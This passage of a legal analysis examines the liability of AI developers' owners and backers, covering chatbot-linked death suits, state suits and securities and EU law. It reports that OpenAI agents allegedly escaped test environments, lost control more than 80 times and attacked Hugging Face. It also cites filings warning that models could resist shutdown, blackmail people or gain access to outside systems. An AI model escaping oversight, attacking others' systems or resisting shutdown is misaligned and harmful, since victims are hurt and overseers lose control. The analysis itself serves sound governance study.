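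The estate alleges that Altman personally overrode safety objections and rushed out GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release while knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short (Fortune, 2025). It also alleges that Microsoft endorsed GPT-4o, helped bring it to market and profited directly from it (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Microsoft's alleged approval fits the theory of direct participation best. Under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, approving OpenAI's budget would be normal for an investor, but deciding that a model had passed enough tests to be released would be much closer to running the dangerous activity. If Microsoft also knew that the testing was inadequate, the estate could try to argue that Microsoft aided OpenAI's tort.

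There is some public evidence that Microsoft had a role in safety. OpenAI said in 2023 that a joint Deployment Safety Board approved either company's decisions to release models above a certain capability level. Insurance Journal notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a document describing the model's tests and risks, credits Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for work on safe deployment. This could support a claim under section 324A, but the acknowledgment doesn't show what the teams tested, whether OpenAI relied on them, or whether Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release in ChatGPT. Microsoft may have reviewed the model only for its own products.

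The allegations about profit and marketing fit another branch of California product law. In *Bay Summit Community Association v. Shell Oil* (1996), a California appeals court held Shell strictly liable for defective plumbing systems made from its plastic resin, because Shell had profited from the systems, played a necessary part in bringing them to consumers, and had substantial influence over how others made or distributed them. A backer that helps sell a developer's models might meet the same test, but an investor that only holds shares would not.

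California lets a plaintiff sue people whose names she doesn't know and add the names later, which can preserve a claim while her lawyers find out who did what. Adams's estate sued twenty unnamed employees and investors, according to Fortune. An earlier complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, by the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, included ten unnamed investors as defendants. At that stage, the plaintiffs don't have to show that a particular investor did anything wrong. To win against an investor, they would need to identify it and prove that it participated, did safety work or knowingly helped.

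Soelberg's estate, with Emily Lyons as its representative, filed a federal suit on 29 December 2025. It concerns his suicide, while the state case concerns his mother's death (Daily Journal, 2026). OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit because it overlapped with the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, reasoning that ChatGPT's design could have contributed to one death without contributing to the other, according to Legal Newsline.

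Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) included investors among those who must defend the case, because Judge Seeborg let the whole suit proceed. He was deciding which court should hear the dispute and didn't rule on whether an investor can be liable.

The state case has moved slowly because it is one of many. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the order on bringing San Francisco's ChatGPT suits before one judge, mentions the Adams case as a possible addition, and Legal Newsline reports that the case later joined a dozen others. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least fifty, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft, according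 to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law would hold OpenAI responsible.

No court appears to have ruled on Microsoft's liability for any of these deaths. If one does, evidence about the Deployment Safety Board could be very important because it might show whether Microsoft made decisions about GPT-4o, gave advice, or only received reports.

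### How much an owner could owe

The amount a defendant owes depends on the legal theory and the state. Suppose a jury puts the harm from the hospital attack at $12 billion, with $8 billion for medical costs, lost earnings and other economic losses, and $4 billion for pain and grief. It assigns 90 percent of the fault to the developer, which has no money left, and 10 percent to the cloud company for its careless review.

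In California, a careless defendant can owe all of the economic loss but only its own share of the non-economic loss. The cloud company would owe the $8 billion economic loss plus 10 percent of the $4 billion non-economic loss, or $8.4 billion. Florida generally makes a careless defendant pay only its own percentage of the total, so the company would owe $1.2 billion there. If a California court held the cloud company strictly liable as one of the companies that supplied a single defective product, the families could collect the whole $12 billion from it. A founder who lost a veil-piercing case would also owe the full amount, though he might be unable to pay it.

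The developer's bankruptcy wouldn't necessarily protect its owners. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan couldn't cancel injured people's claims against the Sackler family, Purdue's owners, without those people's consent. A rich backer may therefore be the most valuable defendant, even with a small share of the fault.

The ratings below are estimates based on these rulings, since no court appears to have held an AI developer's owner or backer liable for an injury.

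| Theory | What triggers it | Controller | Minority backer | Passive fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing | Dominating the company and misusing its separate status | Weak; moderate if the company was a deliberately underfunded shell | Very weak | Almost none |
| Direct participation | Personally directing the dangerous activity, such as ordering shorter tests | Strong if it gave the order | Moderate if it approved or directed a release | Almost none |
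| Negligent safety work (section 324A) | Taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly | Moderate if it reviews releases | Moderate if the developer relied on its testing | Almost none |
| English parent-company duty | Supervising safety, or publicly claiming to | Moderate | Weak unless it supervises safety itself | Almost none |
| Component supply | Supplying a defective part, or helping build a part into a defective design | Weak unless it also supplies technology | Moderate for a model or safeguard; weak for standard computing power | None |
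| Aiding a tort | Actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help | Moderate if it knew and pressed ahead | Weak for routine services; moderate for tailored help | Almost none |

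## Government enforcement and securities claims against controllers

Injured people who sue an owner have to show that the owner itself did something wrong. State attorneys general can sue before anyone is hurt, and shareholders can sue over false statements that cost them money. One kind of shareholder claim is based on the owner's control alone, and the owner has to prove that it knew nothing.

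### California's suit against OpenAI and its controller

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls it. The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *OpenAI-Klage*, the German investor site AktienCheck, citing Reuters, calls the suit the first by an American state to focus on cyberattacks by AI models.

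California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI left safeguards off its experimental models and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

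Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He says OpenAI misled the public about how tightly it controlled its tests, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires him to show that anyone was physically injured. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), published by the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta says the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

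He wants a court order requiring safe testing and proper monitoring, the return of money and profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, each defendant would owe $200,000. If the court counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that the complaint alleges, according to AktienCheck, each defendant would owe about $44 million. Penalties for misleading statements can add up faster. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties that reached about $302 million because the company had circulated misleading material about its pelvic mesh implants so many times.

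OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot". Bonta may quote that remark to show how serious the danger is, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. No court had ruled on either claim when the suit was new, and a ruling on the merits is probably far off.

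### What California says the Foundation did

The complaint's first paragraph defines "OpenAI" as the Foundation, the company and a hundred unnamed defendants. The introduction then blames "OpenAI" for the testing, the public assurances and the missed signs, without describing any decision the Foundation made separately.

Bonta will need more than that to win against the Foundation. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court held that the Unfair Competition Law doesn't make one business liable for another's practices. Foreign lottery sellers had used Visa's logo in their mailings, but Visa wasn't liable because it hadn't taken part in the mailings or controlled them. Public nuisance liability also depends on the defendant's own part in creating the hazard. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), paint companies were liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing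 the danger, and making the paint would not have been enough on its own.

The Foundation's power over safety gives Bonta a better argument than he would have against an ordinary shareholder. He could ask whether its safety committee approved the July tests, knew about earlier escapes or had a chance to stop the testing. He could also look for public assurances from the Foundation itself. If he finds only that the same people sat on both boards, the Foundation can argue that they made the testing decisions as company directors.

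Bonta also supervises the Foundation as a charity. Any penalty against it would reduce the charitable assets he negotiated to protect, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A court order might therefore be more useful to him than a penalty. It could require the safety committee to supervise testing, which Delaware law probably doesn't require of a controller.

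### Florida's suit and the nonprofits' suit

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users, filing on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, fraud, public nuisance and breaches of Florida's deceptive practices statute, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida is seeking damages and up to $10,000 for each violation.

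Altman's liability would come from what he did as an executive, whether or not he owned shares. Florida Attorney General Uthmeier alleges in his office's *Complaint* (2026) that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and chose which features went into production. These allegations, which Florida still has to prove, fit the rule in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), in which a Florida appeals court held that individuals are liable under the deceptive practices statute only if they took a direct part in the improper dealings.

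Uthmeier is also more specific than Bonta about the Foundation. Much like the plaintiff in *Mall*, he says that it sets its subsidiaries' policies and publishes the rules for how the models should behave. He makes this allegation to explain why a Florida court has authority over the Foundation, but it could also support his main claims. If the Foundation wrote a rule that made ChatGPT dangerous, or published a false assurance, that would be its own conduct. Under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, setting general policies would not be enough to make it liable.

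On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* accuses the companies of building systems they can't control. The OpenAI Foundation is a defendant here too, but the complaint again groups it with the company as "OpenAI".

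The nonprofits want only a court order, so no owner would owe them damages. Unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property because of an unfair practice, as private plaintiffs have had to do since 2004. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) may help them, because California's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice, provided it wasn't simply preparing to sue.

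| Suit | Controllers and executives named | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, Altman | Microsoft and other investors; OpenAI's other directors |
| Nonprofits, 12 November 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg; Alphabet; Anthropic's founders and trust; Microsoft and Amazon |
| California, 16 November 2026 | OpenAI Foundation; 100 unnamed defendants | Altman and other directors; Microsoft |

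Google is a defendant in the nonprofits' suit because it develops its own models, although it also owns a large stake in Anthropic. None of the three suits names a company as a defendant for backing another developer's models. Private plaintiffs have sometimes targeted investors too. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), filed for Scott Winters, names Altman as a defendant and leaves room for ten unnamed investors.

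The state suits may leave backers out partly because a backer can't easily carry out the order a state wants. Only the people who run or supervise OpenAI's tests can make those tests safer. Bonta can still replace one of his unnamed defendants with Microsoft or a director if he finds evidence that either took part.

### A false statement about testing in a prospectus

Investors could still sue an owner that no attorney general has sued. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares to the public and which contains the prospectus. If the statement contains a materially false claim, or is misleading because it omits a fact, buyers can sue the company, the underwriters, everyone who signed it and every director. They don't have to prove that anyone lied on purpose.

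A developer might write in its prospectus that it tests every new model for the ability to escape before anyone uses it, even though staff skipped the test for the newest model to meet a launch date. The developer sells 500 million shares at $80 each. Three months later an agent escapes, reporters learn about the skipped test, and the shares fall to $50.

Buyers who still hold their shares could claim up to $30 for each one, or $15 billion in total. If the defendants proved that $10 of the fall came from a slump in all AI shares, the maximum would drop to $10 billion. Buyers also have to trace their shares to the offering, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), which becomes difficult once insiders' older shares are trading too. They don't have to show that anyone was injured, so an escape that harmed no one could produce a larger claim than one that killed several people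 if it lowered the share price more.

The company has almost no defense if the statement was false and important to investors. A director can escape liability by proving that she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held an outside director liable even though he had joined the board shortly before the offering, because he had relied on assurances from the company's leaders without checking the facts. A director of the AI developer would likewise be unwise to rely on the chief executive's word about the escape tests. She should at least ask someone to compare the prospectus with the test records.

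This is a much stricter standard than the oversight duty, because carelessness is enough for liability and the director has to prove that she was careful. The company's exculpation clause doesn't protect her from federal claims by investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission considers indemnity for these claims contrary to public policy, so she may have to depend on insurance. An outside director owes only her own share of the damages unless she knew that the statement was false, in which case she can owe all of them.

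The rule applies only to what the company tells investors. If the prospectus contains no specific claims about escape tests, skipping one may be reckless without making any statement false. Section 11 therefore gives directors a strong reason to check safety claims, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove the claims that are hardest to check.

### When control is enough to bring a claim

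Section 15 of the same Act extends liability to anyone who controls a company or person liable under section 11, "by or through stock ownership, agency, or otherwise". The controller owes the same damages as the party it controls unless the controller did not know the facts behind the claim and had no reasonable ground to believe they existed.

Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies a similar rule to other securities violations, including fraud in annual reports and in private share sales. The controller avoids liability if it acted in good faith and didn't directly or indirectly induce the violation. The underlying fraud is harder to prove than a section 11 claim, because the plaintiff must show that someone knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

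In the example, the developer's founder might have a majority of the votes but no job there and no board seat. The buyers could sue him under section 15 without showing that he wrote or approved the statement. He would then have to prove that he neither knew about the skipped test nor had reason to suspect it. He would probably lose if the head of security had emailed him about it, but he would have a good chance if he had never discussed testing with anyone.

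Congress requires directors to investigate, but the text of section 15 doesn't require controllers to do so. A controller who asks about testing and gets a worrying answer loses a defense he might have kept by not asking.

Courts disagree about how much a controller's passivity protects it from liability. In *Howard v. Everex* (2000), the federal appeals court covering California held that plaintiffs don't have to show that a controller took part in the fraud, but that a lack of participation can support its good-faith defense. The appeals court covering New York requires plaintiffs suing under section 20(a) to show some culpable participation by the controller. In *Hollinger v. Titan Capital* (1990), the court covering California required a brokerage firm to supervise its salespeople properly to claim good faith. An AI developer's controller has a looser relationship with the staff who write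 a prospectus than a brokerage has with its salespeople, so a court might not require the same supervision.

Federal law also has no equivalent of Delaware's one-third minimum. Under the Commission's rules, control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or something else. Microsoft's stake is too small for it to be OpenAI's controller under Delaware law, but buyers could argue that its contracts with OpenAI give it control for federal purposes. They would need evidence that Microsoft could direct OpenAI's policies generally. Supplying computing power and owning a large stake would probably not be enough.

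Anthropic's controllers are much easier to identify. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic calls itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Buyers could sue both the founders' company and the trust as controllers under section 15, since each elects directors. The trust's lack of a financial stake might help show that it acted in good faith, but section 15 doesn't exempt controllers that don't share in the profits. The trust may have little money to pay a judgment. The two founders who serve as chief executive and president are also directors, so buyers could sue them directly under section 11.

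### What developers have told investors about safety

Anthropic devotes 93 pages of its IPO filing to risks and acknowledges that models could resist being shut down, blackmail people or gain access to outside systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also says that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a further warning that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

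After such warnings, a buyer would have trouble claiming that Anthropic had promised safe models. General warnings don't excuse a specific false statement, though, and a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the appeals court covering California let shareholders sue Alphabet on this basis. Alphabet had told them that its risks hadn't materially changed, although it allegedly knew about a security flaw that had exposed users' data on Google+, its social network. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A developer that warns it "may" lack time to evaluate a model would face the same kind of claim if it had already released one without the promised evaluation.

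The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Even if he is right, tone is a poor basis for a lawsuit. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A company therefore takes much less legal risk by writing "We believe our testing is adequate" than by writing "we ran this test on every model".

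Disclosing a risk to investors can help other plaintiffs. The four nonprofits cite Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe might be uninsurable as evidence that the technology is too dangerous. Anthropic still had good reason to include the warning, because the nonprofits may never win the order they seek, while investors in its public offering could claim very large damages if it had hidden a known danger.

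OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026, but federal fraud rules already cover its private share sales. If it described its tests falsely to a private buyer, the buyer could sue the company for fraud and try to hold the Foundation liable as its controller under section 20(a). Bonta alleges in his suit that OpenAI's assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring were misleading. If OpenAI repeated those assurances in a prospectus and they proved false, its directors and the Foundation would struggle to argue that they had no reason to check them after the suit.

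Shareholders have sued the leaders of Microsoft, an OpenAI backer, accusing them of praising the company's AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while it infringed copyrights and fell behind competitors (Law360, *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*). The claims concern Microsoft's statements to its own shareholders and don't involve safety.

### How European law might reach an owner

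The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Since August 2026, Article 101 has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models for intentional or negligent violations. A fine can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article doesn't extend the fine to the provider's owners.

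European competition law can hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's offence. It treats the two as a single "undertaking" if the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. In *Akzo Nobel v. Commission* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission can presume such influence when a parent owns all of a subsidiary, and can fine the parent without proving that it took part in the offence. European data protection law uses the same concept to base the maximum fine on the whole group's turnover.

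A developer inside a bigger company could face a much larger maximum fine if the fine were based on the group's turnover instead of the provider's. If the provider had €20 billion in turnover and the group had €400 billion, the maximum would be €12 billion instead of €600 million. Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to providers and "their" turnover, so the Commission would seem to have a weak case if it argued that the Act should follow competition law. No court appears to have decided the question. An owner can still become a provider itself, for example by selling the developer's model under its own brand.

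The EU's new Product Liability Directive is aimed at companies that make or supply products, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, an injured person can claim from the component's maker as well as the product's manufacturer, without proving carelessness. A component can be software or a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, if the product's manufacturer supplied it or agreed to its inclusion. Each company liable for the same damage can owe the full amount.

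A backer that supplied a faulty safety filter for a developer's chatbot could therefore be liable to someone the chatbot injured in Europe, but a backer that supplied only money could not. Liability for supplying cloud computing is less certain, because the claimant would have to show that the cloud service was defective and made the chatbot defective. The directive may also not cover an agent that escapes during internal testing, since the developer hasn't yet sold the model or put it into service in Europe.

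Of these routes, only sections 15 and 20(a) let a claimant rest its initial case against a controller on control alone, and section 20(a) does so only in some courts. The controller can still avoid paying by proving its defense. Section 11 applies to directors because of their office and gives them a defense only if they investigated. Under the state laws and the EU rules, an attorney general, regulator or injured person must identify something the owner itself did, published or supplied. For a controller that holds no office, such as the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust, a false prospectus is therefore the most likely way to become a defendant without having made any decision about safety.

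## When exposure makes an investor push for safety or stand back

These liability rules might lead an investor in an AI developer to stay out of safety altogether. An investor that reviews the developer's tests can owe damages for reviewing them badly, while one that never contacts the developer risks almost nothing. The same rules might lead a director of the developer to ask for more safety reports, because the easiest claim against her is that she had none. A simple model shows how large the threat of damages must be to change what an investor does.

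### The gain from intervening

An investor holds a share *s* of a developer worth *V*. With probability *p*, an accident destroys the company and the investor loses *sV*. The investor can demand a safety measure, such as a longer test before release, which costs the company *c* and lowers the probability to *q*. The investor bears its share of that cost, *sc*.

The investor's expected loss is *psV* if it does nothing and *qsV* + *sc* if it intervenes, so the gain from intervening is (*p* − *q*)*sV* − *sc*.

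Suppose the developer is worth $800 billion, the investor holds 27 percent, the measure costs $1 billion, and it cuts the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. These numbers are illustrative. The stake matches Microsoft's share of OpenAI in October 2025, but nobody knows the real probabilities. The investor's shares are worth $216 billion, so the lower risk saves it $432 million on average. Its part of the cost is $270 million, so it gains $162 million on average. The other shareholders gain $438 million.

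Suppose the investor may also owe damages *L* after an accident. If only owners who intervene are liable, intervening adds an expected payment of *qL*. If every owner is liable, the investor expects to pay *pL* if it does nothing and *qL* if it intervenes, so intervening saves it (*p* − *q*)*L*. If only owners who fail to intervene are liable, intervening saves it *pL*.

| Who owes damages | Gain from intervening | Gain if *L* is $20.25 billion |
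|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (*p* − *q*)*sV* − *sc* | $162 million |
| Only owners who intervene | (*p* − *q*)*sV* − *sc* − *qL* | Zero |
| Every owner | (*p* − *q*)(*sV* + *L*) − *sc* | $202.5 million |
| Only owners who fail to intervene | (*p* − *q*)*sV* − *sc* + *pL* | $364.5 million |

If only investors who intervene are liable and the damages exceed $20.25 billion, the investor will not intervene, even though the measure would benefit every shareholder and the public. Making every owner liable for the same amount adds only $40.5 million to the investor's gain from intervening, because the measure prevents one accident in five and the investor would owe damages for the other four whether or not it intervened. In this example, liability only for those who intervene discourages intervention four times as strongly as liability for every owner encourages it.

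The deterrent is much weaker if the measure works well. If the measure halved the risk, the investor would gain $810 million before liability, and damages would have to exceed $162 billion to deter it. The deterrent is strongest for modest precautions, such as another week of testing or a second opinion, which are also the ones an outside investor is most likely to ask for.

Making owners liable only for failing to intervene has a different problem, because it can reward interventions that don't reduce risk. Suppose the investor gets the developer to commission a $100 million safety review that has no effect on the risk. The investor's share of the cost is $27 million, but intervening spares it $202.5 million in expected damages, so it would pay for the useless review. A court would have to examine whether the intervention was effective, which Delaware's judges were reluctant to do in the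 second Boeing case.

Actual law is a mixture of these rules. Let *a* be the chance that an investor who intervened has to pay after an accident, and *b* the chance that one who stayed out has to pay. Liability encourages intervention only if *bp* is greater than *aq*. In the example, *b* must be more than 80 percent of *a*. That's very unlikely for the cloud company in the hospital case, since the families' best claims against it depend on what its engineers did. For a director who received a specific warning, *b* is probably higher than *a*, because the oversight duty is aimed at people who ignore such warnings. A backer and the director it appointed could therefore respond to the same accident risk in opposite ways.

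### Relaxing the assumptions

Under the harshest rule in the model, an investor that intervenes pays damages however careful it was. In practice, a careful investor would usually have a defence. If courts wrongly blamed careful investors after one accident in ten, expected damages would fall from $162 million to $16.2 million, and intervening would still be worth about $146 million. The investor's choice depends largely on whether it trusts a jury to recognise reasonable care after a disaster, when a test that nobody ran looks like an obvious omission.

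In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence standard is particularly useful when the harm could exceed the developer's wealth. Under strict liability, a developer with less than a trillion dollars loses everything whether it causes one trillion dollars of damage or five, so it has no reason to choose the smaller risk. Under a negligence standard, extra care might free it from liability altogether. Its general counsel can then argue for good safety practice as protection against insolvency.

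In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety regimes:

- A basic regime costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1 percent.
- An advanced regime costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 percent.
- A comprehensive regime costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 percent.

Ramakrishnan says negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the more expensive regimes. His numbers support this for the advanced regime but not really for the comprehensive one. Under strict liability, the basic regime costs the developer $60 million including expected damages, and the advanced one costs $75 million, so the developer picks the basic one. If courts excused a developer that had adopted the advanced regime, that regime would cost only $50 million and become the best choice.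 But the developer's expected damages with no precautions are only $100 million, so it would never pay $200 million for the comprehensive regime, even though moving to it from the advanced one prevents another $800 million of expected harm.

A rich backer could in principle close that gap, since plaintiffs could collect from its assets too, but research on lending suggests some caution. In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (1995) modelled a lender, a business owner who might be unable to pay for an accident, and a possible victim, and found that making the lender liable can increase the number of accidents. A lender that expects to pay damages charges more for the loan, which leaves the owner with less profit when nothing goes wrong and so less reason to prevent accidents. Partial lender liability worked best in his model, along with a rule that the owner must put in a minimum amount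 of their own money.

Replying to critics, Pitchford (2001) accepted that this perverse effect is weaker when the creditor has deep pockets and bargaining power. The biggest AI backers have both. They also hold shares and can ask for safety measures directly, so they have options other than charging more.

Small shareholders are much easier to deter from intervening. In the example, damages cancel the gain from intervening when they reach $75 billion multiplied by the investor's share, which is $20.25 billion for a 27 percent holder and $750 million for a 1 percent holder. The small holder receives a much smaller part of the benefit, but someone injured by its careless advice could sue it for as much as they could sue a large holder.

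A diversified fund may also own the developer's rivals. Suppose it holds 1 percent of each company. If it owned only the developer, its gain from the safety measure would be $6 million. But perhaps $700 million of the measure's $1 billion cost is business lost to rivals during the delay. The fund gets its share of that business back through its stakes in the rivals, so its cost falls from $10 million to $3 million.

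An accident might also send customers to the rivals. If the rivals gained $500 billion in value from the developer's collapse, the fund would lose much less from the accident, and its gain from the safety measure would be only $3 million. Or the accident might lead governments to shut down much of the industry. If the rivals lost $700 billion, the fund's gain would be $27 million. So whether diversification makes an investor more interested in safety depends largely on whether the investor expects one developer's disaster to hurt the others. Google faces a similar question because it competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it.

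Insurance can strengthen or weaken an investor's incentive to intervene, depending on the liability rule. Suppose a policy pays the first $5 billion of the investor's damages. If only interveners are liable, the policy raises the gain from intervening from zero to $40 million. If only bystanders are liable, it lowers the gain from $364.5 million to $314.5 million. An insurer could restore some of the lost incentive by charging a lower premium when the developer tests properly.

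Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think an insurance premium a company must pay now could influence it more reliably than a speculative future lawsuit. But they caution that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may monitor their customers less well than people hope, and that some AI risks may be impossible to insure.

An investor that plans to sell soon has less reason to push for safety. Suppose half the risk falls after the sale, and buyers can't tell whether the developer ran the longer test. The investor now saves only $216 million on average but still bears $270 million of the cost through a lower sale price, so it would lose $54 million by intervening. Holding whoever owns the shares at the time of the accident liable won't fix this, because the original investor will have sold. Keeping investors liable after they sell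 could. Test results that buyers trust could also help, because buyers would pay more for a safer company.

These calculations also depend on the investor's own estimate of the danger. Van der Merwe and his colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies that deploy most eagerly are the ones that most underestimate the risk. The same could be true of those companies' backers. A backer that thinks the measure would cut the risk from 0.1 percent to 0.08 percent would expect to lose about $227 million by demanding it. Even if staying out made it liable for $20.25 billion, it would still expect to be about $207 million worse off by intervening. Probably only evidence that it is wrong about the risk would change its mind.

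For the largest harms, even an accurate estimate isn't enough to make an investor support every worthwhile safety measure. Suppose the accident would cost the world $10 trillion. Reducing its probability by 0.2 percentage points is then worth $20 billion to society. Without liability, the investor will support the measure only if it costs less than $1.6 billion. Liability of $20.25 billion for every owner raises that limit to $1.75 billion. The investor would still oppose a $5 billion measure, even though its benefit to society would be four times its cost.

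### Reasons not to find out

The model assumes that the investor knows how risky the developer's system is. In practice, somebody has to run a test, write down the result and pass it on, which creates evidence for a later lawsuit. That evidence could help prove that an investor aided a tort, or defeat a controller's defence to a claim over a false prospectus.

Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, and he thinks this is one of the most serious problems with using tort law to govern frontier AI. A company that tests for a danger and finds it has produced evidence that its product can cause that harm and that the company knew. Evidence that it knew can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. The company can also cite the testing as proof of its diligence, so it still has some reason to test. Ramakrishnan finds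 the problem especially disturbing in AI because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do.

The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. Ramakrishnan points out that the riskier way to release a model can be the harder one to sue over. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove that the attacker used that model. A developer can log how people use a model if it keeps the model on its own servers.

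In 2024 van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested strict liability for certain risks as one possible remedy, reasoning that a company that owes damages regardless of care has less need to avoid evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan is now more sceptical. Under strict liability, evidence that the company knew about a danger would still increase punitive damages, and evidence that its model caused the harm would cost the company even more than it does now. His later view seems right, at least for a company that doubts plaintiffs could trace the harm to its model without such evidence.

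He is writing about developers, which can fix the flaws they find, but an investor may learn about a flaw and be unable to get it fixed. Let *f* be the chance that the investor can persuade the developer to fix it. If the developer doesn't and an accident follows, the investor loses its stake and, because it knew, also owes *L*. If we ignore the cost of the test and the repair, finding out is worthwhile only if *f* × *sV* is greater than (1 − *f*) × *L*.

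With $216 billion at stake and damages of $20.25 billion, the investor should want to know about a flaw if it has at least a 9 percent chance of getting it repaired. With a 1 percent stake, worth $8 billion, it would need about a 72 percent chance. Liability based on knowledge is therefore unlikely to give a controlling investor a financial reason to avoid safety reports, because it can usually get flaws repaired. Such liability is much more likely to affect a small investor or a backer with only a board observer, who may hear about every flaw but has no vote on what to do. Knowing about a serious unpublished flaw can also prevent an investor from legally selling its shares, which gives it another reason not to ask.

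Meta's handling of its research on teenagers is some evidence that companies do respond in this way. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" their research to reduce Meta's potential liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). The four documents at issue dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Meta said these were routine discussions with lawyers and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. Williams didn't decide whether the researchers had followed the advice.

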